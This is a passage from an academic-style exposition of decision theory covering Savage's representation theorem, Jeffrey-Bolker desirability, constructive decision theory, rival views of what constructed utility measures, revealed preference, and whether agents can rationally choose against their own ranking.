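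What remains is utility. Every act with finitely many outcomes now corresponds to a lottery, which gives each outcome the probability of the event that leads to it. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between acts that correspond to the same lottery, and that her preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with P2 supplying independence. P6 also guarantees an event of any probability we want, so we can stage a standard gamble with a 70% chance of Paris even though nobody gave her the number. The construction of utility then proceeds as it did for lotteries. For any acts f and g,

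f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g), where EU(f) = P(E₁)·u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)·u(xₙ)

and E₁ is the event on which f gives outcome x₁, and so on.

### Constant acts

Savage's axioms cover only preferences among acts, so he has to define preference between outcomes. He does this with constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. An agent prefers a swim to a game of tennis if she prefers the act that gives her a swim in every state to the act that gives her tennis in every state.

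This works only if an outcome is worth the same to her in every state. Savage imagines someone who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water, which seems to break P3. He replies that the outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a suit or a racket. The location of the picnic doesn't change how much those experiences are worth.

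But the better this reply works for P3, the more problems it creates for P0. If a refreshing swim is an outcome, some act gives her a refreshing swim in every state, including those in which the picnic is on a dry hill. In Bradley's starker case, the value of a life insurance payout depends on whether the buyer is alive, so the outcome should be described as "payout and dead". P0 then requires the buyer to rank acts that give her this outcome in states where she is alive.

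The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage answered that an outcome is ultimately an experience, and that impossible acts serve as "something like construction lines in geometry", so an agent can say whether they would be attractive without being able to perform them. Bradley finds neither answer convincing. He would usually rather be amused than sad, but not when a close friend has just died, so even the value of an experience depends on the state. It is also hard to see what would count as a reasonable preference about being paid and dead while alive.

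### Why the probabilities are not unique

Suppose there are two states, in which an agent is healthy or ill, and that we can represent her preferences by giving each state a probability of 0.5 and using one utility scale for both. Now change the probabilities to 0.75 for healthy and 0.25 for ill, and multiply all her utilities in the ill state by three. For an act that gives her x if she is healthy and y if she is ill,

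0.75·u(x) + 0.25·3·u(y) = 1.5 × [0.5·u(x) + 0.5·u(y)]

Every act's expected utility is now one and a half times what it was before, so the ranking of acts is unchanged. An act with original utilities of 4 if healthy and 8 if ill goes from an expected utility of 6 to 9, and one with original utilities of 10 if healthy and 0 if ill goes from 5 to 7.5.

The first description is of someone who thinks she is as likely to be ill as healthy and values money equally in both cases. The second is of someone who thinks she is three times as likely to be healthy as ill, but would value money three times as much if she were ill. They buy the same insurance and accept the same bets. Savage's egg test can't distinguish them either, because both are indifferent between $100 if healthy and $100 if ill. Telling them that they are ill and watching what they choose wouldn't help, because multiplying every utility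 in that state by three doesn't change any preference within it.

P3 doesn't rule out the second description, since it requires only that outcomes keep their order in each state. Bradley shows that the same problem arises whatever the original probabilities are. With n states, we can give every state a probability of 1/n and multiply the utilities in each state by n times its original probability. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so the new description fits the same preferences, with differences in utility replacing all the differences in probability between states.

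Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only if we assume that the agent's utility function is the same in every state. His axioms do not require us to use such a utility function, and Bradley calls the choice arbitrary. The theorem is still correct, but it does not establish that the resulting probabilities are the agent's real degrees of belief.

### Bolker and Jeffrey: preferences among propositions

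Savage's theory is also awkward when the agent's choice affects which state occurs. Someone with generous fire insurance may become careless, which makes a fire more likely, but Savage's method requires the states to be independent of her acts. To restore independence, she would have to describe the states in terms of everything that links insurance to fires.

Jeffrey, a philosopher, avoided these problems by giving up the separation of acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, all three are propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. An act is a proposition that she can make true at will. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory.

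The theory's central formula gives the desirability of a disjunction. If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some probability, then

Des(X or Y) = [P(X)·Des(X) + P(Y)·Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The desirability of "X or Y" is the average of the desirabilities of X and Y, weighted by how likely each is. If X has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.1 and desirability 2, then "X or Y" has a desirability of (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8. The same formula applies to acts. "I buy insurance" is true if the agent buys it and there is a fire, or buys it and there is no fire, so its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those two cases, weighted by how likely each is if she buys. Causal decision theorists dispute these weights, because an act can be evidence of a state without causing it.

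The main axioms express qualitative consequences of this formula. If X is better than Y, then "X or Y" must rank between them. Another axiom tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally desirable, and Z is a better proposition incompatible with both. If the agent is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", then X and Y must be equally likely, because adding either one as an alternative to Z lowers the desirability by the same amount. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every suitable Z, whether Z is better or worse than X and Y.

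This test compares only propositions that are equally desirable. When one is better than the other, probability and desirability can compensate for each other, as they did in the example of illness. Suppose an employee is waiting for a letter that will promote her, dismiss her or change nothing. Two sets of numbers fit her preferences:

| | Probability, version 1 | Desirability, version 1 | Probability, version 2 | Desirability, version 2 |
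|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No change | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No change or dismissal | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Dismissal | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

Both versions obey the averaging formula and put the six propositions in the same order. In version 1, she considers promotion and dismissal equally likely, and dismissal is as far below no change in desirability as promotion is above it. In version 2, she considers promotion three times as likely as dismissal, and dismissal is three times as far below no change as promotion is above it.

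Savage could have compared the probabilities an agent gives to promotion and dismissal by offering her a choice between a prize if she is promoted and the same prize if she is dismissed. This assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in both cases. Jeffrey's agent has no such bets to rank, because what she values about a promotion is part of being promoted and can't be offered as a separate prize.

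In general, if P and Des represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X)·[c·Des(X) + d]

Des′(X) = [a·Des(X) + b] / [c·Des(X) + d]

for any numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc greater than 0, so long as c·Des(X) + d is positive for every proposition and equals 1 for one that is certain to be true. The letter example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1. If some propositions were good without limit and others bad without limit, any c other than 0 would make c·Des(X) + d negative somewhere. Then c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique. With a limit on either side, there are many.

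Theorists have restored uniqueness by including more of the agent's judgments. James Joyce starts from both the agent's preferences and her ranking of propositions by likelihood. Bradley adds conditional propositions, of the form "if this is true, then that is", which bring back something like Savage's acts.

### What each theory assumes and delivers

| | Ramsey | Savage | Bolker and Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|---|
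| **What the agent ranks** | Outcomes, and bets with two prizes | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Propositions |
| **Special assumption** | A neutral proposition believed to degree one half | Constant acts, with outcomes that have the same value in every state | Propositions that can always be divided into more specific ones |
| **Probability** | One function, if all prizes give the same ratio | One function, if utility does not vary with the state | Usually many functions |
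| **Utility** | Interval scale | Interval scale | Usually less than an interval scale |

Savage gets definite probabilities by asking for preferences about acts that nobody could perform. Jeffrey uses only preferences about things the agent believes might happen, but these often don't determine even which of two events she considers more likely. His theory is also more permissive about the Allais choices. "I take Mixed and win nothing" and "I take Ten and win nothing" are different propositions, so the agent may give them different desirabilities, and the averaging formula then doesn't forbid her to choose Sure and Ten.

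An agent could violate some of Savage's axioms without being irrational. The philosopher Patrick Suppes separated axioms that express rationality from structural ones, which a theorist adds to make the proof work, and he counted only P5 and P6 as structural. Joyce also counts P0 and completeness as structural. Bradley thinks only transitivity and the sure-thing principle are clear candidates for principles of rational preference. He treats P3 as a rule about how to describe outcomes, and P4 as a rule about how preferences should fit with beliefs. If he is right, an agent who has no opinion about some impossible act violates an axiom without being irrational, and a case against deliberate deviation has to rest on transitivity and the sure-thing principle.

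### Constructing the states and outcomes as well

An observer can see which option an agent picks, but not what she thinks it would lead to in each state. Bradley therefore doubts that anyone could apply Savage's theorem using only her behaviour. The theorist writes down the states and outcomes, and the agent may not think of her choice in those terms.

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start instead from instructions in the agent's own language, such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". An instruction contains tests (statements about the world) and simple choices, and may contain other instructions. They prove that if the agent's ranking of instructions satisfies certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers the instruction with the higher expected utility.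 Her preferences may be incomplete.

The states are built from the tests. Suppose the tests are four statements about interest rates: that the rate will be 4% in the first period, 5% in the first, 4% in the second, and 5% in the second. These can be true or false in 16 combinations. If the agent knows that the rate will be either 4% or 5% and will not change, only two combinations remain. When the agent's preferences are incomplete, the states have to contain more information than the tests do.

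In place of independence, Blume and colleagues use a cancellation axiom. Suppose that, however the tests turn out, two lists of instructions lead to the same simple choices the same number of times. Then the agent cannot prefer every instruction on the first list to its counterpart on the second. For example, compare these pairs:

"if t then a, else b" with "if t then a, else d"

"if t then c, else d" with "if t then c, else b"

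The instructions on the left lead to a and c if t is true and to b and d if t is false, and so do those on the right. So she can't prefer the left-hand instruction in both pairs, because she would have to prefer b to d when the shared part is a, and d to b when the shared part is c. That is the Allais pattern, and the axiom excludes it without referring to probabilities, states or outcomes.

The approach can also represent someone who treats two descriptions of the same event differently. A patient who has not noticed that "at least 90 of 100 survive" and "at most 10 of 100 die" are equivalent may treat them as separate tests and can then maximise expected utility over states that a doctor would consider impossible.

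The drawback is that many sets of states and outcomes fit the same preferences. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Konrad Grabiszewski that if an agent's preferences in a finite problem are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, then some set of states and outcomes makes her an expected utility maximiser. An observer who finds that she has broken the sure-thing principle has therefore shown this only for one set of states and outcomes, and needs a reason to think that this set matches the agent's own view of the decision.

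## What the constructed utility is

Each of these constructions assigns utilities to an agent who may never have thought about her preferences in numbers. In the holiday example, Rome got a utility of 0.7 because the agent was indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris. Philosophers disagree about whether the 0.7 also describes something else about her, such as how much she wants to go to Rome. The answer affects what it would mean for her to deviate from expected utility.

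### Three views of utility

Thoma (2021) gives the everyday example of someone who drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and thinks the mug very probably contains it. Many philosophers read expected utility theory as a refined version of this kind of explanation, with probabilities in the role of belief and utilities in the role of desire.

Constructivists reject this reading. They hold that coffee has a higher utility than tea because the agent prefers it, and never the reverse. Her utilities summarise her preferences without explaining them, just as a country's average income summarises what its citizens earn without explaining why they earn it.

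Many economists hold a related view. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2009) describe a representation theorem as a precise statement of what a model predicts about choice. The model's story, in which the agent forms probabilities and maximises an expectation, need not be literally true. Suppose an economist explains why a man insures his house by assuming that he cares only about money and always dislikes risk. If the model also predicts how the man insures his car, the economist can keep using it even though the man plays poker with his friends. Dekel and Lipman still care about the story, because a plausible one gives them more confidence in the model's predictions about new cases. They are discussing prediction, so a man's departure from the model shows a limit of the model rather than a mistake on his part.

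Interpretivists hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of her preferences. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". David Lewis, who developed the fullest interpretivist theory, also used evidence other than preferences, including what the person has seen and heard. Interpretivists can say that someone really wants coffee, but they deny that her wanting it is a further fact beyond everything she prefers and does.

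Realists think the strength of an agent's desire for coffee helps cause her preference for it. The numbers a representation theorem produces may measure this strength, as a thermometer measures temperature, or they may correspond to nothing in her mind.

### Representable as a maximiser

Suppose that the strengths of an agent's desires are given by a function v, which is always positive. She does not rank lotteries by the average of v. She uses the probability-weighted geometric mean, which raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

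v(x₁)^p₁ × v(x₂)^p₂ × … × v(xₙ)^pₙ

Now let u be the natural logarithm of v, so that v = e^u. The product becomes

e^[p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)]

The exponent is the expected value of u. Since e^x increases with x, the lottery with the highest geometric mean of v is also the one with the highest expected value of u. The agent therefore satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and their construction assigns her the utility function u.

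| Holiday | u | v = e^u |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 2.72 |
| Rome | 0.7 | 2.01 |
| Lisbon | 0.4 | 1.49 |
| Village | 0 | 1 |

She is indifferent between Rome for certain and a coin toss between Paris and Lisbon. According to u, she is indifferent because the step from Lisbon to Rome is as large as the step from Rome to Paris. According to v, the step up to Paris is larger (0.70 against 0.52), and the coin toss has an average value of 2.11, above Rome's 2.01. On this account, she is indifferent only because she ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of v, which is a cautious rule. We cannot tell from any choice among lotteries which account is right. If v measures the strength of her desires, she satisfies every axiom without maximising their expected strength.

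Degrees of belief raise the same problem, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that impossible events get 1 and certain ones get 10. To keep the ranking of options unchanged, alter the rule as well. For each state, multiply b by the utility of the outcome and then subtract that utility once. The walker with the umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.6, so b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather:

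Take: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45

Leave: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

These are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4, and the same multiple holds for any option. Her preferences therefore fit equally well with her having probabilities and maximising expected utility, or with her having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and following Zynda's rule.

Zynda concluded that only what all such descriptions share can be real, and that they share only the order of her beliefs, from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, think this discards too much. People also find some things much more likely than others, and the size of the difference helps explain, for example, how long they deliberate before a bet.

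Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, argues that Zynda's conclusion doesn't follow. Rods of 2 and 3 metres measure 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead record each length as 10 to the power of its number of metres, the rods get 100 and 1,000, and their combined length gets 100,000, so we multiply instead of adding. Addition on the metre scale still represents something real about the rods, even though it doesn't carry over to the other scale. In the same way, b could be another notation for the degrees of belief that p describes.

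Elliott compares realists who disagree about how much two descriptions can differ and still describe the same state of mind. Numerical realists think only one set of numbers correctly describes someone's degrees of belief. Scalar realists allow the unit to change. Structural realists, including Elliott, allow the notation to change if the decision rule changes to match.

| Alternative to p with expected utility | Numerical realist | Scalar realist | Structural realist | Constructivist |
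|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p, usual rule | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| 9p + 1, Zynda's rule | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| 10^p, a multiplying rule | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Distorted beliefs, with an attitude to risk that cancels the distortion | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Other probabilities, with utilities that vary by state | Different | Different | Different | Same |

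Elliott tests whether we can translate the beliefs on their own and the utilities on their own, number by number, and still get the same preferences. Zynda's example passes because b depends only on p. The earlier example of the healthy or ill agent fails because the old utility of an outcome doesn't determine the new one. To move from even odds to odds of three to one, we had to triple the utility of an outcome if she is ill and leave it unchanged if she is healthy.

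Elliott's examples rescale beliefs, but his test also applies to the geometric mean. Since e^u depends only on u, the two accounts of the holidaymaker pass the test, and a structural realist should treat them as two descriptions of the same psychology. A realist who insists that they differ needs evidence about the gaps between the holidaymaker's desires that doesn't come from her choices under risk, such as how disappointed she would be to get Rome instead of Paris.

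### From representation to obligation

Representation theorems could be used to measure someone's beliefs and desires, or to justify claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished these uses. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can serve neither purpose without an extra assumption about the mind, and that no version of this assumption is both credible and useful.

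They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but somehow leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe, and he carries it out. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it gives him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe his beliefs and desires. They add that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one.

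To infer people's beliefs and desires from the theorem, one must therefore assume that these match the probabilities and utilities it constructs. This assumption could be an empirical claim or a definition.

The strongest empirical claim is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers are their actual degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments on Allais-type choices against this claim, as well as everyday behaviour. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could reply that they enjoy a large percentage discount for its own sake, but if every habit and impulse counts towards utility, then utility is only what remains of preference after we account for belief.

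A weaker claim is that expected utility theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, are equally abstract and predict choices better. They acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour. A still weaker claim is that if a person's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the numbers would describe her. There is no evidence for or against this, since psychologists have never studied such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

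Alternatively, a theorist could define "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. Experiments can't refute a definition, but most people break some axiom and so would have no utilities in this sense. Anyone who did have them would already be maximising expected utility, so advising them to do it would be trivial. If the advice were instead to acquire utilities, it wouldn't help anyone choose, because any option would be best given some probabilities and utilities.

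The same gap appears in a common argument for expected utility theory:

1. Your preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.
2. If they do, you can be represented as maximising expected utility.
3. So you ought to maximise expected utility.

The premises show only that you ought to be representable in this way. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, drinking the aged whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, Jones has done everything the premises require. The conclusion needs the further premise that when a theorem gives someone a unique probability function and utility function, these describe her actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this Representation Accuracy. Holmes put this assumption in doubt,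 and it is again either an unsupported empirical claim or a definition that makes the conclusion trivial.

David Christensen tried to avoid this problem in his argument that degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. His premise is that if you are more confident that B will happen than that A will, you ought to prefer a prize if B happens to the same prize if A happens. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this constrains only the order of the beliefs. Suppose we replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8, and replace 1 with infinity. The order is the same, so the agent still bets as Christensen requires, but her degrees of belief are nothing like probabilities. A similar premise for utility would be worse, because we would have to assume that people ought to rank options by the expected strength of their desires, which is what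 the argument was supposed to prove.

One could settle for the conclusion that people ought to choose as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think that this makes the theorem irrelevant, because the conclusion only restates the first premise. Their objection seems hasty, because it is far from obvious that a few conditions on how someone compares options force her to average utilities by probability. Dekel and Lipman point out that without a proof that the axioms are sufficient, a theorist could not rule out that expected utility also has some unattractive requirement that nobody had noticed.

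A constructivist can also accept the weaker conclusion, since she doesn't think maximising is a duty in addition to following the axioms. But she then has to defend each axiom on its own merits. A realist who wants the stronger conclusion needs an argument about desire itself. Meacham and Weisberg would judge the norm of maximising expected utility as we judge moral principles, by its advantages and its fit with our considered views about cases. Kenny Easwaran argues for expected utility without using a representation theorem.

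### Interpreting imperfect agents

An interpretivist may deny that Holmes could have Moriarty's desires. If Holmes protects Adler at every opportunity, it is hard to see what would make it true that he wants her in danger. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it assumes the connection between mind and preference that needs defending.

Lewis's theory offers a defence. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains that Lewis took decision theory to be a tidied-up version of what people already mean by "belief" and "desire". On this view, the link is neither a bold psychological conjecture nor a new definition, and it needs to hold only roughly and only for typical people. A brain state counts as a desire for whisky if, in people generally, it has the causes and effects that such a desire normally has. Jones may be in that state and still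 pour the whisky away, because he is atypical. The injured Holmes is possible for the same reason.

This flexibility requires Lewis to give up the idea that someone's choices determine what she believes and wants. He argued that even a complete record of her choices and sensory evidence would fit many different systems of belief and desire, so he restricted which systems a person could have. Elliott agrees, and thinks theorems like Savage's tell an interpreter very little. They seem to show that choices are enough only because the theorist has already described them in terms of states and outcomes.

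Elliott nevertheless thinks that a different theorem could help with ordinary people. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott extends Ramsey's method to someone who may not notice that two propositions are equivalent, whose degrees of belief may not be probabilities, and who maximises expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. The axioms constrain only her preferences about those gambles.

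Suppose we measure someone's desires using simple bets and find that Rome is halfway between Lisbon and Paris for her. Faced with a more complicated gamble, she turns down an option that is better according to those utilities. If this breaks one of Savage's axioms, his theorem gives her no utilities, but Elliott's approach lets us say that she has them and has failed to maximise expected utility. We still have to assume that she really follows the rule for the simple bets, since Elliott's theorem establishes only that we can represent her as following it. Because its axioms cover so little, the theorem can't explain or predict her preferences as a whole.

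Elliott also asks whether preferences are more basic than utilities. Preferences can run in a circle, as the self-torturer's do, but utilities can't. So it seems that people can have preferences without utilities but not the reverse, which gives constructivists and interpretivists some support. But Elliott doubts that preferences settle everything, because beliefs also respond to perception and reasoning, and we miss this if we define beliefs only by their effects on choice.

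### Whether utility measures welfare

Welfare economists have argued over the same gap. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a society in which each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He proved that if society's ranking of lotteries also satisfies the axioms, and ranks two lotteries equally whenever every member is indifferent between them, then it orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare.

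Amartya Sen objected that these utilities come from preferences about risk, and that the theorem gives no reason to think they measure how well off anyone is. John Weymark later developed the objection. Suppose each person's welfare is v = e^u, where u is their utility. In a society of two people whose utilities have equal weight, one outcome gives them utilities of 0 and 2, and another gives them 1 each. Harsanyi's sum is 2 in both cases. But total welfare is 1 + 7.39 = 8.39 in the unequal outcome and 2.72 + 2.72 = 5.44 in the equal one, so a utilitarian would prefer the unequal outcome.

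Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the risks a person would take for an outcome show how much it matters to her, and that no better measure is available. Sen and Weymark can accept that risk attitudes are evidence of how much an outcome matters, but they argue that the axioms don't establish this connection. There may also be no precise quantity to measure. Thoma (2026) observes in *The precision fallacy* that economists model people as if they had precise attitudes, when these are often fuzzy.

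### What each view allows

For a constructivist, an agent can choose against her ranking if preference is a judgement and not just choice. If she breaks an axiom, she has no expected utility to maximise, so the only objection is that she ought to satisfy the axiom.

Interpretivism allows lapses, since the best overall account of someone's desires needn't fit everything she does. Persistent departures from that account are harder to allow. If Jones pours away every whisky he is given, we have less and less reason to say that he wants to drink it. Deliberate departures are harder still, because a person's reason for departing is also evidence of what she wants. If Jones explains that he poured the whisky away to prove that he could, an interpreter will probably conclude that he cared more about proving it than about the drink. Lewis's version allows more of these departures, since what Jones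 wants depends partly on how the same state works in other people.

Realists can make sense of both weakness of will and breaking an axiom. They must also recognise a third kind of deviation, in which an agent satisfies the axioms and acts on his preferences, but those preferences go against what his beliefs and desires favour. Jones deviates in this way when he prefers to pour the whisky away and does so. Even a successful defence of every axiom wouldn't show that he is irrational, so a realist who thinks he is has to show separately that preferences ought to follow the expected strength of desire.

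## Choosing against one's own ranking

Economists who identify preference with choice are committed to saying that nobody can choose against her own ranking.

### If choice defines preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to free the theory of consumer choice from any appeal to states of mind. On the approach that he began, revealed preference theory, an agent prefers x to y if she sometimes chooses x when y is available and never chooses y when x is available. It takes three lines to show that deviation is then impossible:

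1. An agent prefers x to y only if she never chooses y when x is available.
2. She has just chosen y when x was available.
3. So she does not prefer x to y.

If she said yesterday that she ranked x higher, then she was mistaken or insincere, or she has since changed her mind.

A theorem gives this definition some support. Daniel Hausman sketches the proof in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Let xRy mean that the agent is willing to choose x from some set that contains y. The proof assumes that her choices satisfy the "weak axiom of revealed preference": if xRy, then whenever she is willing to choose y from a set that contains x, she is also willing to choose x from that set. R is complete, because she will choose at least one of x and y when she has only those two. R is also transitive. Suppose that xRy and yRz, and that she is offered all three. If she is willing to choose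 z, then by the axiom she is willing to choose y, and if she is willing to choose y, she is willing to choose x. She must be willing to choose at least one of the three, so she is willing to choose x, and therefore xRz.

If an agent's choices are consistent, the options she is willing to choose from any set are exactly those ranked highest in the ranking R, so she can never choose against it. An agent with inconsistent choices can't do so either, because no such ranking fits her choices. For example, she might take only tea when offered tea or coffee, but only coffee when offered tea, coffee or juice.

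The theorem does not show that R is what the agent prefers. Hausman's example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is only drugged, so he could have eloped with her, and R therefore ranks death above eloping with Juliet. But Romeo took the poison because he didn't know that eloping was possible, not because he preferred death to it. To fix this, Thoma proposes describing the options as the agent sees them, so that Romeo chose death over life without Juliet. Hausman replies that an observer would then need to know Romeo's beliefs to say what he had chosen, whereas Samuelson wanted to rely only on what can be observed.

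People also have preferences about things they can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept his proposal, which helps explain why he makes it, but the answer is up to her. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper (2008) discusses Amartya Sen's related point that if behaviour reveals a preference, it must reveal some inner state, and that people sometimes hide that state. A collector may walk past the painting she wants most so that the dealer will lower the price.

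The argument that deviation is impossible therefore depends on its first premise. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, a theorist can start from choice and treat preference as a formal summary of it, or start from preference and derive choice from it. A theorist who starts from preference can't use a definition to rule out deviation. Romeo isn't an example of deliberate deviation, though, because he acted by mistake.

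### The charge of emptiness

Piper argues that if the claim that agents maximise utility is meant to cover everything they do, it is either empty or inconsistent. Suppose an agent has ranked all her ends and then pursues some other end that conflicts with that ranking. A utility theorist ought to say that she has acted irrationally. But a revealed preference theorist treats her action as conclusive evidence that she has changed her ranking, so whatever she does confirms the claim. Piper adds that people can pursue ends that are not their own. Wives, for example, have traditionally been expected to pursue their husbands' ends, and some have done so even though they opposed those ends.

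A revealed preference theorist can answer that the weak axiom excludes some patterns of choice, such as the one with the tea and coffee. This is true only if the agent's tastes stay the same between the two choices. If the theorist may always say that the tastes changed, the axiom excludes nothing. Even with fixed tastes, the axiom restricts only combinations of choices, so no single choice could count as a departure from the agent's ranking. Revealed preference theory therefore cannot be used to judge whether a particular departure was rational.

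The claim that agents maximise utility might avoid being empty if it meant that every agent ranks maximising utility above all her other ends. Piper thinks this is inconsistent. To rank it there, an agent would have to compare its drawbacks with those of her other ends, which assumes that she could give it up. But if the claim is universal, she can't. Piper would therefore restrict the claim to some areas of life, and she allows that it may work well for investments or insurance.

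The charge of inconsistency is less convincing than the charge of emptiness. Hausman, like the constructivists, treats utility as a summary of preferences and denies that people seek it. Piper herself accepts that an outside observer could use utility maximisation as a standard for judging actions. Expected utility theory needs only this standard, and an agent can meet it without making it one of her goals.

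### Preference as an overall judgement

Hausman defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation", which ranks options by everything the agent considers relevant. His example is Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. People would ordinarily say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise. On Hausman's account, she preferred to stay at home, because the promise is one of the things that matter to her.

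An agent could in principle choose against its own judgement of what is better, but Hausman leaves very little room for this. He assumes that anything other than beliefs and constraints influences choice only by influencing preferences, so only random errors can make an agent choose against its preferences. He also says we can regard this assumption as more a modelling decision than a substantive requirement of rationality. But a modelling decision can't establish that people never do what they judge to be worse.

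Hausman's account is still useful for examining supposed cases of deviation. People often choose against a partial ranking, such as one based only on how much they would enjoy each option or how good each would be for them. Such choices are consistent with expected utility theory. The theory faces a problem only if a person can rationally choose against her ranking based on everything she considers relevant.

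### Weakness of will

In 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson defined a weak-willed action as one that an agent does intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to her and judging that, all things considered, it would be better. Messerli and Reuter, in *Decisions Against Preferences*, give the example of Larry, who believes it would be better to stay in his room and be faithful to his girlfriend than to have an affair with his flatmate, but then tries to seduce the flatmate.

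The best case for calling Larry rational is that he knows what he is doing and has a reason for it, since he expects to enjoy himself. But he had already taken that pleasure into account when he judged that staying in his room would be better, and he has no further reason that could justify going against that judgement.

It is more plausible that Larry's judgement was sincere and failed to control what he did than that he really preferred the affair. On this reading, his deviation is deliberate but not rational. Some people who say they were weak may really have preferred what they did. But if this were true of everyone, nobody would ever have given in to temptation, and people who think they have would be wrong about their own judgements at the time.

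A sense of duty, like lust or laziness, can lead someone to act against her own judgment. Davidson describes a person who is comfortable in bed but gets up to brush her teeth out of duty, although her teeth are strong and she judges that it would be better to stay where she is. He thinks that she can't understand her own behaviour and that she finds something absurd in it.

### Sen's commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that people sometimes act on a principle against their own preferences, and that doing so need not be irrational. He called this commitment and distinguished it from sympathy. Someone acts from sympathy when she helps a friend because the friend's distress upsets her, and helping makes her feel better. Acting from commitment would mean helping because she thinks it right, even though she expects to be worse off for it.

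Messerli and Reuter tested whether people see their own choices in this way. They asked participants to imagine having agreed to help an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture the next morning. The morning turns out warm and sunny, and friends invite them to a lake for the day. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, "all things considered", and then said what they would do. In each version of the story, about 31% of those who chose to move the furniture had rated the lake higher. The pattern was significantly different in a control group, which chose between a beach holiday and a city trip.

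Some participants might have rated only how pleasant each option would be. Messerli and Reuter therefore ran a second study in which they first told people to consider all the positive and negative aspects of an event. The result hardly changed overall, with figures of 37% for the acquaintance and 26% for the colleague.

These studies are weaker evidence for Sen than they seem. The choices were hypothetical, and each group had only about 40 to 50 people. Participants rated the options "independent of how you decide in the end", wording that may have encouraged them to leave the promise out. The second study's instructions used the example of a trip to Europe, weighing good food against jet lag, homesickness and a missed work meeting. None of these involves breaking a promise, so a participant could follow the instructions carefully and still rate only how well each day would go for her.

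Hausman thinks Sen's examples seem to show people choosing against their preferences only because Sen ties preference to self-interest. Sen wrote that in normal usage, preferring something can be identified with being better off with it. Hausman answers that people have many preferences that don't concern their own welfare. Parents who choose shoes for a seven-year-old are thinking about the child's feet, and a driver who attacks another in a fit of rage wants to harm someone, not to benefit himself. On this view, the person who moves the furniture gives up a pleasant day but does what she prefers.

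Much of this dispute is about the word "preference". *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists use one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what she should do, and actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Hausman also distinguishes what people want from what is best for them, but he uses "preference" only for the overall ranking.

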